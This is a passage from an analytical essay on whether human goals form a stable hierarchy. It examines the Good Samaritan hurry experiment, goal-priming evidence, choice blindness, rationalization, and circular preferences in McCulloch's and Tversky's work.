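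Someone who thinks that people weigh everything on one scale has a simpler answer: the cause outweighs the food. The logarithmic formula must be changed to allow this, because ln(food) falls without limit as food approaches zero, so no cause of finite worth could justify fasting to death. With ln(1 + food) instead, going from 10 units to none lowers the value of food by ln 11 − ln 1 = 2.40, so a striker to whom the cause is worth 3 will fast to the end. But anyone can choose the number 3 after learning how the strike turned out. The explanation would be more convincing if the striker's earlier sacrifices for the cause, such as lost wages or years in prison, had already suggested a value of about 3.

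## Hurried seminarians: goals that depend on the situation

The Minnesota volunteers lost interest in their friends only after long hunger. In an experiment at Princeton in December 1970, a remark about being late seems to have been enough to make theology students walk past a man who might have been ill. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, took the idea from the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite, both religious officials, pass a man whom robbers have left half dead, and a Samaritan, a religious outcast, stops to help him. The researchers imagined that the priest and the Levite were busier than the Samaritan. If being busy can decide whether people help, helping may not have the fixed weight that the stability claim gives it.

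### A man in a doorway

Each student read a short passage and prepared a talk on it. Nineteen read the parable, and the other 21 read about jobs that suit seminary graduates. An assistant then sent each student to the building next door to record the talk. He told some students that they were late and should hurry, others that the people there were ready for them, and others that they would probably have to wait a few minutes.

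The route led through an alley, where a shabbily dressed man sat slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed. The man, who was working for the researchers, coughed twice and groaned as the student went by. He then rated the student from 0, for failing to notice that he might need help, to 5, for refusing to leave him or insisting on taking him somewhere such as the infirmary. Any rating of 2 or more counted as help. A student could get a 2 by walking past and then telling the assistant in the next building about the man.

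The researchers analysed data from 40 students, excluding seven who became suspicious or whose sessions went wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages they reported.

| What the assistant said | Students | Helped | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| There would be a short wait | 8 | 5 (63%) | 3.0 |
| The others were ready | 22 | 10 (45%) | 1.8 |
| The student was late | 10 | 1 (10%) | 0.7 |

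The effect of hurry was statistically significant, but it probably would not have been if two more of the ten late students had helped. Questionnaires about the students' religion did not predict who would help. One measured how far a student treated religion as a means to other ends, and another measured how far he treated it as an end in itself.

Of the students who were to speak on the parable, 53% helped, compared with 29% of those who were to speak on jobs. This difference was not significant, but a rough 95% confidence interval for it runs from −6 to +54 percentage points. The experiment is famous partly for the claim that the topic of the talk made no difference, which a sample of 40 students is too small to establish. Darley and Batson sometimes word the result carefully, but they also write of a "lack of effect".

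### Outweighed, inactive or unnoticed

Perhaps the late students weighed helping against punctuality and chose punctuality. Suppose a student values helping the man at 5, and the delay from stopping counts as a loss of 1 when nobody is waiting for him and 7 when somebody is. Stopping gives him a net gain of 4 in the first case and a net loss of 2 in the second, although his concern for helping and for punctuality is the same in both. Darley and Batson think something like this happened to the students who seemed anxious after leaving the alley. They point out that these students were hurrying because the experimenter was depending on them, so they had to choose between helping the man and helping the experimenter.

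But some students said afterwards that they had not seen the scene as calling for a decision. Such a student may have realised that the man was ill and walked on because his wish to help, which he has on other days, wasn't active. Or he may have seen a figure in a doorway and only later worked out that the man was in trouble.

The delay from stopping doesn't explain why nine out of ten late students didn't tell the assistant next door about the man, which would have taken only a few seconds. Embarrassment may have kept some of them quiet, since reporting the man meant admitting that they had walked past him. The ratings suggest that others had not understood what they saw. The ten late students scored 7 points in total, and the one who helped must have scored at least 2. The other nine could score only 0 or 1 each and had at most 5 points between them, so at least four scored 0. In interviews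 afterwards, almost all the hurried students mentioned the man as possibly needing help, but only "on reflection".

Of these explanations, only the inactive wish threatens stability, because it describes a student who sees the man's trouble, would lose little by helping, and is unmoved by an end that moves him at other times. If the student thinks he would lose too much by stopping, his weights have not changed, and if he doesn't notice the trouble, he lacks information rather than a wish to help. The experiment can't show whether any student's wish was inactive, because lateness may have changed what he would lose by stopping, his attention and his wish to help all at once.

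The topic of the talk is a better test of stability than the hurry, because it didn't change the consequences of stopping. If students who read the parable helped more, that would be evidence against stability, unless they were only quicker to notice the man. The hierarchy view is therefore safer if the parable had no effect, but the lack of an effect is the least reliable part of the result.

### Goals that wait for a cue

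Someone who is learning Italian still wants to learn it while stuck in traffic or asleep. Psychologists describe such a goal as held but not active. In *Motivation*, Bargh, Gollwitzer and Oettingen give the example of a student with an exam on Monday. When she comes home on Friday, she passes a picture of her father, her model for doing well at school, and gets out her notebook and starts work without consciously deciding to. On this account, memory links goals to cues, and the cues people happen to encounter help determine which of their goals they pursue.

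The pull of a goal can then be written as *a* × *w*, where *w* is its weight and *a*, between 0 and 1, is how active it is. If helping has a weight of 5 but *a* is only 0.2, its pull is 1, and even a small inconvenience could outweigh it. A cue that changes *a* without changing any consequences counts against the claim that ends are stable, even if *w* stays the same, because that claim is about the ends people act on. The formula can explain behaviour only if somebody can measure *a* separately from that behaviour.

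Much of the evidence for goal activation comes from priming experiments, in which people meet a cue without realising that it might affect them. In *The Automated Will* (2001), Bargh, Gollwitzer and colleagues gave some students a word-search puzzle containing words about achievement, such as "strive" and "succeed", and gave others a neutral puzzle. The first group found more words in later puzzles. In another experiment, a voice on an intercom told people to stop working, and 57% of the primed group carried on, compared with 22% of the others.

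*Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (Harris, Coburn and colleagues, 2013) reports two attempts to repeat the basic result. In the first experiment, with 98 people, the primed group did slightly worse. The original experiments had found a stronger effect after a five-minute delay, so the researchers added that delay in a second experiment, with 66 people, but again found no effect.

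The meta-analyses are more favourable. *From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016) combined 133 studies and found an average effect (*d*) of about 0.35, which would put the average primed person ahead of about 64% of unprimed people. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) covered 351 studies and found an average effect of 0.37. Both teams concluded that the effect remained after they allowed for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results.

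I would not put much trust in that reassurance, because the effect is small and so were many of the experiments.

If the true effect were 0.35, an experiment with 98 people would detect it only about 40% of the time. The two failed replications are therefore weak evidence against an effect of that size. But small experiments should then have failed often, so a published record of mostly successes would suggest that many failures are missing. This seems to have happened in research on reminders of money. Lodder, Ong and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Money Priming*, found an average effect of 0.31, along with several signs of publication bias. In studies with plans registered in advance, the effect was close to zero.

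It is still safe to say that people hold goals they are not pursuing at the moment, and that an open reminder can prompt them to act, as it may have done for the people who thought about why vitamins mattered to them. It is much less certain that a few words in a puzzle can do this without people noticing. Other evidence suggests that people sometimes choose goals from habit. Gershman describes an experiment by Cushman and Morris (2015) in which people made a series of three decisions. They tended to pursue a previously rewarded goal efficiently, even when another course of action would have been better overall.

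### An active goal and its rivals

An active goal may also suppress other goals. In *Forgetting all else*, Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski (2002) report six studies of this effect, which they call goal shielding. When a goal people were committed to became active, their other goals came to mind less readily. The size of the effect depended partly on their commitment to the goal and on how anxious or depressed they were.

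The suppression was stronger when the other goal served the same overarching purpose, and weaker when it helped achieve the active one. For someone who runs to keep fit, running should therefore suppress thoughts of swimming more than thoughts of buying running shoes. This gives the hierarchy view some support, because it suggests the mind treats goals differently according to what they are for. *Inhibition in goal systems* (2008) offers a different explanation, based on the finding that recalling one thing can make related things harder to recall. The suppression could then be a side effect of memory rather than a way of protecting a commitment.

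In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) tested whether people stay with a goal after a better one appears. Thirty people played a game in which they filled nets with seafood. On each turn they chose octopus, crab or fish, and the quantity of each on offer drifted over time and sometimes jumped. Players earned a reward only when they filled a net, and a net could hold only one kind, so a player who switched from crab to fish lost all the crab in the net.

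Suppose a player's net holds 100 units and already contains 40 of crab. If the offers stay at 10 units of crab and 30 of fish per turn, the player needs six more turns to fill the net with crab but only four to start again with fish, so the player should switch. With 70 units of crab already in the net, finishing would take three turns, and the player should stay with crab. Progress is therefore a good reason to persist only when it makes finishing quicker than starting again.

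To find that point, the researchers used a model that simulated possible future offers and chose the seafood likely to fill the net soonest. The model described the players' choices better than simpler rules did, but all 30 players were more reluctant to switch than it predicted, and increasingly so as the net filled. They also became less sensitive to the offers, and the decline was greater for a good offer of another seafood than for a collapse in the offers of the one they were collecting. Paying less attention to the alternatives could explain this difference, which a fixed bonus for staying would not obviously produce.

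A separate task supports this explanation. The three seafood symbols flashed in random places, and players then had to click where each had been. They were faster and more accurate at locating the symbol they were collecting, and their accuracy for it improved the longer they had pursued it. Players with a larger advantage for that symbol also tended to persist more in the earlier session (a correlation of 0.50).

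Holton and colleagues also tested 23 people with brain damage. Five of them had damage in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, and these five persisted less. They filled their nets faster than the other patients and did no worse than healthy people of the same age. The review *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement* says that part of this region may convert the values of different options into a common currency. If the game requires that conversion, the five patients must have done it with what remained of the region or with other areas. Five patients are too few to settle the matter.

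Crab and fish were both means to the same reward, so overcommitment in this game is more of a problem for transmission than for stability. A player who turns down a faster way to fill the net values the crab more than its contribution to the reward justifies. *Building momentum* (Aenugu and O’Doherty, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with another task, in which people had to keep choosing a goal until they reached a target. People took account of which goal was likely to succeed, but gave too much weight to the progress they had already made. The paper attributes this to momentum, in which progress adds value to a goal and that value carries over to later choices. The attention account instead attributes overcommitment to reduced attention to the alternatives.

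Stubbornness may still be useful outside the laboratory. Gershman cites a 2025 paper by Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, for the idea that persistence can help when many goals compete for attention, rewards are rare, or thinking takes a lot of effort. Someone who reconsidered what to cook at every step of a recipe might never finish making dinner. If persisting saves enough thought to make up for the occasional bad decision, a general habit of it serves a person's ends, even though it wastes turns in the fishing game.

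The attention results also suggest how the seminarians could have missed the man's distress. Darley and Batson thought that hurry had narrowed what the students took in. If their active goal was to reach the next building, it may have drawn their attention away from everything else in the alley. Their failure to notice would then be partly an effect of the goal, which would make it harder to separate what they wanted from what they knew.

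### Help, if there is time

A defender of the hierarchy view can reply that the students' end was always to help if there was time. Conditional ends are common. A woman who wants to comfort her friends when they are sad isn't disappointed to find them happy. She has the same end every day, even though what she does depends on how her friends feel.

A condition explains behaviour only if it also predicts something new. If the late students' goal was "help, if there is time", they would have helped as often as the others if the assistant had caught up with them before the alley and told them that the recording was running half an hour behind. They would also have given any help that takes almost no time, but most of them did not mention the man when they arrived. The defender could add a second condition, that helping must not be embarrassing. That may be true, but it needs its own test, such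 as giving the students a way to report the man anonymously.

Sometimes the condition merely sums up how a person weighs two ends. Suppose helping the man is worth 6 to a student, and each minute he keeps somebody waiting subtracts 2. He will stop if it makes him two minutes late but not if it makes him five minutes late. We can use these two numbers to predict what he will do for any other delay, so we can test the explanation. If he walked past when stopping would have made him only one minute late, something other than this weighing must have affected his choice.

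Another defence is to count helping while late and helping while early as different things, like drawing for fun and drawing for a certificate. This is reasonable here because helping while late has a different consequence for the person who is waiting. Without such a difference, the defence would only redescribe what the students did.

It also matters whether people would accept the condition as part of what they want. Many of the students would probably have accepted "help, if nobody is waiting for me", but few would have accepted "help, if I have just read the parable of the Good Samaritan". If a larger experiment showed that the parable made students help more, and not merely by making them more observant, one could still write that condition into their ends. But it would describe what prompted them to help, and they would have good reason to deny that it was part of what they wanted.

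## Identical stockings and swapped photographs: several goals at once and reasons given afterwards

People often deny influences that did affect them. In a long series of experiments on emergencies, Darley and another American psychologist, Bibb Latané, found that people were less likely to help when there were other witnesses. They asked participants about this in every way they could think of, but the participants kept insisting that the other people had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson, in *Telling more than we can know* (1977), used this and much other research to argue that people have little ability to report what causes their behaviour. The causation claim requires that a person's ends produce the act. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, the ends people name when asked why they acted may not have produced it.

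### Four identical pairs

In their best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson ran what looked like a consumer survey in a shop. They showed 52 passers-by a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality, and why. People tended to choose pairs towards the right, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

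*Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, gives the share for each position. The numbers of people in the table are calculated from these shares, and the last column comes from a simple model of the choice, which is described below.

| Position | Share choosing it | People | Share if each comparison were a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftmost | 12% | 6 | 12.5% |
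| Second | 17% | 9 | 12.5% |
| Third | 31% | 16 | 25% |
| Rightmost | 40% | 21 | 50% |

If all four positions were equally attractive, an imbalance this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. But Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people with the smell of the garments, so that figure slightly overstates the strength of the evidence.

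Later results are mixed. Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006), in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, found the preference with only one spatial arrangement. Shoppers in Californian supermarkets tended to take identical products from the middle of the shelf, whereas Nakajima and colleagues found that Japanese shoppers favoured the right. Which item people take can depend on something as trivial as which hand is free. In an earlier study, Nakajima put a blood-pressure cuff on one of each student's arms to get them to use one hand. Those using their right hand took 62% of their items from the rightmost row, and those using their left took 63% from the leftmost.

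Nisbett and Wilson also found that people said things had influenced them when those things had no detectable effect. They had 152 students read a scene from a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some passers-by may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

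### Did position cause the choice?

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that position was at best a remote cause of the choice. The passers-by looked at the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right. If they compared each pair with the one before and preferred the new pair when it was no worse, they would end up choosing the rightmost, since the pairs were identical. They could then truthfully say that they had chosen on quality and not on position. Newell and Shanks compare them to a woman who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

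This rule is too strict, because everyone who followed it would choose the rightmost pair, and only 40% did. In a looser version that fits better, people compare each new pair with their favourite so far and, finding no difference, choose between the two as if by tossing a coin. The first and second pairs from the left would each have to win three tosses, which happens 0.5³, or 12.5%, of the time. The third would have to win two (25%), and the rightmost only one (50%). These shares are close enough to the real ones for chance to explain the differences in a sample of 52. Other rules would fit such a small sample too, but this one shows that the passers-by could have produced the pattern without any preference for the right-hand side.

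Even on this account, people were wrong to think the pair they chose was better than the others. The interviewer had given them the aim of finding the best pair, which explains why they were comparing stockings at all but not why they ended up with the fourth pair instead of the first. So the causation claim may be true of the activity as a whole but false of its result.

In *Restrictive and dynamic conceptions of the unconscious*, Ingram and Prochownik (2014) think the distinction between remote and immediate causes is a weak point in Newell and Shanks's case. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends a similar distinction, arguing that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A man might know how he compared the stockings without knowing what made him start on the left.

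A simpler objection, from a philosopher's commentary on Newell and Shanks, is that the pairs were identical, so nobody had a good reason to prefer one and any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. Testing introspection this way is like testing colour vision in dim light. A fairer test would use choices that people make for a reason, but the experimenter would need to know the reason.

Some research on judgment comes close to this. In a 2006 study by Lagnado and colleagues, which Newell and Shanks describe, people learned to make predictions from several cues and, after each prediction, rated how much they had relied on each cue. These ratings agreed closely with the researchers' separate estimates, based on the predictions, of how much each cue had influenced them. An older study of 13 stockbrokers found a correlation of only 0.34 between the weight they said they gave to various facts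 and the weight they actually gave them. Newell and Shanks suspect that researchers in such studies often ask too late or too ambiguously, so people may describe how important a cue is in general instead of how much they used it.

Experimenters can also give people a conscious thought and see what they do. In another commentary on Newell and Shanks, Baumeister, Vohs and Masicampo report that their review of such experiments found extensive evidence that conscious thoughts affect behaviour. They add that unconscious processes probably contribute to all behaviour too. The evidence supports the general claim that conscious thoughts can cause behaviour, but it doesn't show that the reason someone gives for a particular act is what caused it.

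### One act, several ends

A passer-by who stops for a survey probably wants to give a sensible answer and also to get away. Choosing the last pair serves both goals, since it is as good as the others and saves looking back along the row. Psychologists call an action that serves several goals at once a multifinal means. Health is another example, since Hume noted that it serves both comfort and work. Kruglanski, Chun and colleagues repeated the stocking study with athletic socks in 2005 and, according to Nakajima and colleagues, found that people preferred the socks on the right only when they were short of time. This makes sense if wanting to finish quickly affected the choice.

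Chun, Sleeth-Keppler and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments, reported in *Multifinality in Implicit Choice* (2011). They activated a background goal without telling participants, then asked them to choose between options for some stated purpose. People tended to choose the option that served both goals. But the background goal had no effect if the option that served it would undermine the stated purpose. The preference for the option that served both also disappeared if people had already achieved the background goal in another way.

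Transmission predicts the loss of that advantage. However, these experiments relied on priming, so they are open to the same doubts as the word-search studies in the previous section.

Having more goals usually leaves people with fewer suitable means. Köpetz, Faber and colleagues (2011), in *The multifinality constraints effect*, point out that a means that has to serve every active goal must meet more requirements. Ten dishes on a menu might satisfy a man's hunger, but perhaps only five of them suit his diet and only two of those are cheap. Köpetz (2007), in *The Quest for Multifinality in Goal Pursuit*, adds that people's preferences among means should shift with whatever other goals they have in mind. A man may order soup today and steak tomorrow because he is thinking about his diet only today, without liking either dish any more or less than before.

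Kruglanski, Köpetz and colleagues reviewed this research in *Features of Multifinality* (2013) and concluded that when several goals are active, people look for means that serve all of them, or at least do not harm any. They added that a means that serves many goals can seem less effective for each of them. For example, people who have used a pen as a laser pointer may become less inclined to choose it for writing. If so, they are misjudging how well the pen writes, but transmission still holds, because they value the pen by what they expect it to do.

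When one means can serve several ends, the hierarchy becomes a network. In a tree of goals, each means serves only one end, so an observer can find the reason for an act by following its branch upwards. In a network, several paths may lead up from the same act. Suppose a woman can cycle to work or take the bus, and getting to work is worth 5 to her either way. Cycling also keeps her fit, worth 2, and gets her outdoors, worth another 2. On the bus she can read, worth 1. Cycling is then worth 9 and the bus 6, so she cycles.

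| What changes | Cycling | Bus | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 6 | Cycles |
| Cycling no longer keeps her fit | 7 | 6 | Cycles |
| Cycling no longer keeps her fit or gets her outdoors | 5 | 6 | Takes the bus |
| Reading is worth 3 | 9 | 8 | Cycles |
| Reading is worth 3 and cycling no longer keeps her fit | 7 | 8 | Takes the bus |

Transmission holds in every row, since removing an end takes away exactly the value it contributed to cycling. But it is hard to say what *the* reason for cycling is. If reading is worth 1, she would cycle even without the fitness benefit, but if it is worth 3, she would cycle only with that benefit, although the ride has the same value in both cases. Getting to work provides more than half of that value, yet it plays no part in her choice of the bicycle over the bus.

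"To keep fit" is therefore a true but incomplete answer to "Why do you cycle?" If she kept cycling after learning that it did nothing for her fitness, she might be doing it to get outdoors rather than for its own sake.

### The wrong photograph

With identical stockings, people had no real preference to explain. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided this problem with a conjuring trick in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. The participant then picked it up and explained the choice. On 3 of the 15 trials, the experimenter used hidden duplicates to hand over the face the participant had not chosen.

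Participants noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. Counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something raises the figure to no more than 26%. When participants missed a swap, they explained why they had chosen a face they had just rejected, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they were now holding. The researchers called this choice blindness. They found few differences in detail, emotion or certainty between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped ones.

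A reason based on a detail that only the rejected face had cannot have caused the choice, so the photograph swap is clearer evidence against the reasons people give than the stocking study is. But a man who praised the other woman's earrings after the swap may still have chosen the first face for a reason, such as its eyes. The two sets of explanations were similar, which might mean that people invent their reasons even when nobody has tricked them, or only that the measures were too crude to tell real reasons from invented ones.

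Hall and colleagues repeated the trick with jam and tea at a supermarket in 2010, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. They noticed no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, so the similarity of the faces may not be the only reason people missed the swapped photographs. Some participants may also have noticed a swap and been too polite to say so. Ressler tried to make it easier to speak up by presenting a task with abstract designs as a pilot study, and thought this might have increased detection. Neither similarity nor politeness rules out choice blindness, but both mean that a detection rate depends a good deal on the setting.

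Politeness also cannot easily explain why people's preferences shift afterwards. In 2014, Johansson and colleagues had people choose between the same faces again. People more often chose a face they had first rejected if the researchers had passed it off as their choice. Taya and colleagues found a similar shift the same year when participants rated the faces later in the session. In most research on how choosing changes preferences, people may rate a chosen item higher just because they already liked it more. A swap avoids this problem because the person had rejected the face.

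Strandberg and colleagues (2018) tested whether such changes last. They asked 140 people for their opinions on political issues, secretly moved some of the answers to the opposite side, and showed participants the altered answers as their own. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. Their opinions had shifted towards the false answers later in the session, and the shift remained a week later. It was considerably larger among people who had also given arguments for the answers, and the researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people. An invented reason can therefore affect what a person later believes or wants, as an expected certificate may have done for the children who drew.

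### Why invent reasons at all?

The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization is Rational* (2020) that inventing reasons can be useful. He defines rationalization as working out, after an act, which beliefs and desires would have made it sensible, and then adopting them. People often act from habit, instinct or social norms, without weighing the consequences. But actions become habits because they have worked, and norms may survive because they help the people who follow them. An act can therefore reflect useful information that the person has never put into words. Rationalizing it turns some of that information into beliefs and desires that the person can reason with later.

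Suppose a cook always soaks her beans overnight and throws the water away because her mother did. When someone asks why, she says that it makes them easier to digest. She had never thought of this before, so it cannot be why she soaked them, though it may be why the custom lasted. Now that she has thought of it, she can use it to decide what to do with lentils. If she comes to care about digestion, then easier digestion becomes one of her real ends.

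Cushman's argument depends on what produced the act. A family recipe may contain generations of experience, but the position of a pair of stockings is not evidence of its quality, and a swapped photograph is not evidence of whom a person finds attractive. People in these experiments were therefore drawing lessons from uninformative acts. Rationalizing might still be a good general habit if most acts come from something more informative than an experimenter's manipulation. To test this, a researcher would have to compare how well people choose after explaining acts based on good habits with how well they choose after explaining random ones.

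The theory supports the causation claim only for acts that come after the one the person is explaining. The cook's concern for digestion may lead her to soak tomorrow's beans, even though it didn't cause her to soak last night's.

### What a "why?" interview can show

Wilson and Nisbett concluded in 1978 that research based on people's own accounts may be a poor guide to what influenced them. These doubts add to those already raised about laddering interviews. It seems that people can give convincing reasons for a choice they never made, may name only one of several ends, and may create an end by describing it.

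Sometimes a reason affects an action without being its motive. Kellogg Insight's *Rationalization in decision making* describes an economic model in which people have preferences but can choose only what they can justify to themselves. A 1979 experiment by Melvin Snyder and colleagues fits this model. Participants could watch a film beside a disabled person or at another screen. When both screens showed the same film, most sat with the disabled person. When the films were different, most chose the other screen, whichever film it was showing. Wanting to see that film was probably not their motive, but having that excuse seems to have made it easier to act on a wish to avoid the disabled person.

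Reasons can also come before a choice. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, propose that people often look for or construct reasons in order to decide. Even a reason made up on the spot could cause the decision, so it matters whether the interviewer asks before or after the choice.

Researchers should therefore treat interviews as a source of hypotheses. If a man says that he runs for his health, a researcher can ask what he would do if running did not improve it or, better, see whether he switches to swimming when a doctor recommends it instead. The researcher should also compare him with runners who have not given a reason. If only the runners who gave their reasons switch, the interview may have strengthened the motive it was meant to reveal.

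### Motives as causes

Psychologists infer motives too. In *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, Murayama and Jach (2025) object to the way many of them use broad motives to explain behaviour. One such motive is the need for competence, central to Deci and Ryan's theory, which is supposed to explain why people explore, practise and stick at difficult subjects. Murayama and Jach agree that it is useful for predicting these things, but object that it is treated as a black box that causes behaviour, without anyone saying what it consists of or how it works. It resembles a little person inside the head who wants to be good at things, and we would then have to explain why that person wants this.

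They offer a model of learning as an alternative. An agent notices a gap in its knowledge and estimates how rewarding the missing information would be. If the estimate is high enough, the agent looks for it. Finding the information is rewarding, so the agent comes to value similar information more. What it has learned also reveals new gaps, and the cycle repeats. Such an agent would explore and persist as if it needed to feel competent, although nothing in the model represents competence. On this view, people notice similar patterns in their own behaviour and call them a motive.

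If the model is right about people, the need for competence is not one of their final ends, and psychologists who put it at the top of a hierarchy have mistaken a summary of behaviour for its cause. But Murayama and Jach acknowledge that the model still assumes something like a motive, since the agent seeks rewarding information. The chain of purposes would then still have a final end, but one much more specific than competence.

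Scarantino (2025), in *Motivational constructs*, replies that explaining how a cause works doesn't stop it from being a cause. On the account he uses, A causes B if changing A is an effective way to change B. If changing people's need for competence changes how much they explore, then the need is a cause, whatever mechanism underlies it. If having an underlying mechanism did disqualify a cause, the variables in Murayama and Jach's own model wouldn't be causes either, because physical processes underlie them, and perhaps only subatomic particles would cause anything. He thinks the real problem is that the need for competence is too varied, since it is supposed to cover both a student exploring degree subjects and a rat exploring a maze.

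Scarantino seems to be right about causes in general, but his test requires researchers to know what they have changed. Murayama and Jach point out that it isn't clear whether self-esteem is part of the need for competence or separate from it. Praising people may alter both, so a change in their behaviour would not show which one caused it. The test works much better for narrow ends, because it is fairly clear what it means to offer somebody a dollar for solving a puzzle or to take the dollar away. Experiments like that provide most of the good evidence that ends cause behaviour.

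In *Higher-order motivational constructs as personal-level fictions* (2025), the philosopher Marko Jurjako attributes Murayama and Jach's problem to mixing two kinds of explanation. One explains what people do by their wants and beliefs, and the other by processes inside them that are not themselves wants or beliefs. "She practised because she wanted to improve" could be a good explanation of the first kind even if it mentions no mechanism. He suggests that Murayama and Jach could strengthen their case by treating some motives as fictions, useful for understanding people though not literally true. The hierarchy view could then survive as a way of making sense of people, but it would have to give up the causation claim for any end that turned out to be fictional.

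In *Human motivation is organized hierarchically, from proximal (means) to ultimate (ends)*, Dubourg, Chambon and Baumard (2025) argue that researchers can explain actions that seem unconnected with survival or reproduction by combining theories of evolved mechanisms with theories of how people organise their goals. People's fondness for exploring imaginary worlds, for instance, might come from a mechanism that evolved because exploring real places was useful.

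This would support the hierarchy view if the evolved mechanism gave people an end, such as discovering new places, and they read novels as a means to it. But biologists also use "ultimate" for a trait's evolutionary function, which, like the parenthood at the top of Kenrick's pyramid, need not be anything a person wants. Sex evolved because it leads to children, but couples go on wanting sex when they use contraception, so they cannot have wanted it only for the sake of having children.

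## Preferences and purposes that run in circles

The woman who cycled to work had several reasons, but they added up to one number, and she chose the option with the higher number. The American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch (1945), in *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets*, argued that no such numbers exist for an animal that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A's number would have to be higher than B's, and B's higher than C's, yet C's would also have to be higher than A's. If these three are all the animal wants, it has no highest good, because it would give up each of them for one of the others. He called this a heterarchy of values, an arrangement in which no element ranks permanently above the others.

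### Six neurons without a highest good

McCulloch thought of purposive behaviour as activity in a closed circuit. An empty stomach, for example, leads through the nerves to eating, which fills the stomach. Each circuit has its own end. An animal that cannot pursue two ends at once has to suppress one, so choosing A over B requires a connection through which A's circuit inhibits B's.

He represented a hierarchy by drawing the circuits one inside another, with each inhibiting all those within it. This drawing fits on a flat sheet without any connections crossing. If the preferences are circular, the innermost circuit must also inhibit the outermost, and the connection between them has to cross the circuit in the middle. This network, which needs just six neurons, can be drawn without a crossing only on a more complicated surface, such as that of a doughnut.

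Nerves can pass over one another, so a brain could easily make the extra connection. Fixed wiring can produce circular preferences, and would produce the same ones every time. McCulloch therefore thought they showed "consistency of a higher order" rather than confusion.

His network shows that circular preferences are possible, but not that anyone has them. He mentioned that experiments in aesthetics, economics and conditioning had found some, but cited none of them. One genuine circle would rule out a common scale for everything. It would not always rule out a highest good, since someone with circular preferences among three desserts may still care more about their children than about any dessert.

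### Five gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) set out to produce circular choices. Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. He noticed that a sensible-looking rule can violate transitivity. Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that the test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, she takes the one with the higher score, and otherwise she takes the more experienced one. Ann scores 120 and has six years' experience, Beth scores 123 and has four, and Carol scores 126 and has two. The employer prefers Ann to Beth and Beth to Carol, but she prefers Carol to Ann.

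Tversky designed five gambles to encourage people to use a rule like this.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each prize as a number but each chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Neighbouring gambles therefore seemed about equally likely to win, so he expected people to choose the one with the larger prize. The difference in chances between a and e was easy to see, so he expected them to choose e, which had the better chance.

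He gave 18 Harvard students a preliminary test and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between each pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in. Six of the eight students' usual choices formed a circle, and by his test the result was statistically significant for five. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Because he screened the students, the results don't measure how common such circles are.

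The students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive. In a second experiment, about college applicants, one student who saw his own circular choices said he must have made a mistake. When he heard the rule that would explain them, he called it a reasonable way to choose.

Tversky thought the same thing happens outside the laboratory. A man who intends to buy a basic car for $2,089 agrees to power steering, then a radio, then better brakes, because each costs little compared with the car. He ends up with a car costing $2,593, and may then decide he would rather have the basic one than pay $504 for the extras. If he would also pay a little for each swap around such a circle, a dealer could keep selling him swaps until he had his original car again and less money than he started with. But Tversky doubted that comparing one feature at a time was irrational. It saves effort,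 and it may work well unless somebody has arranged the options to exploit it, as Tversky had in the laboratory.

### One person, several rankings

The students did not always make the same choice between the same two gambles, and their usual choices might have hidden a simpler pattern. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober illustrate this in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) with a student who meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her a choice between two of three meeting places. She always chooses the one nearer to where she is teaching, which is a different building each day.

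| Day | Nearest | Next | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

Over many weeks, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. Her usual choices form a circle, although her ranking on each day is transitive.

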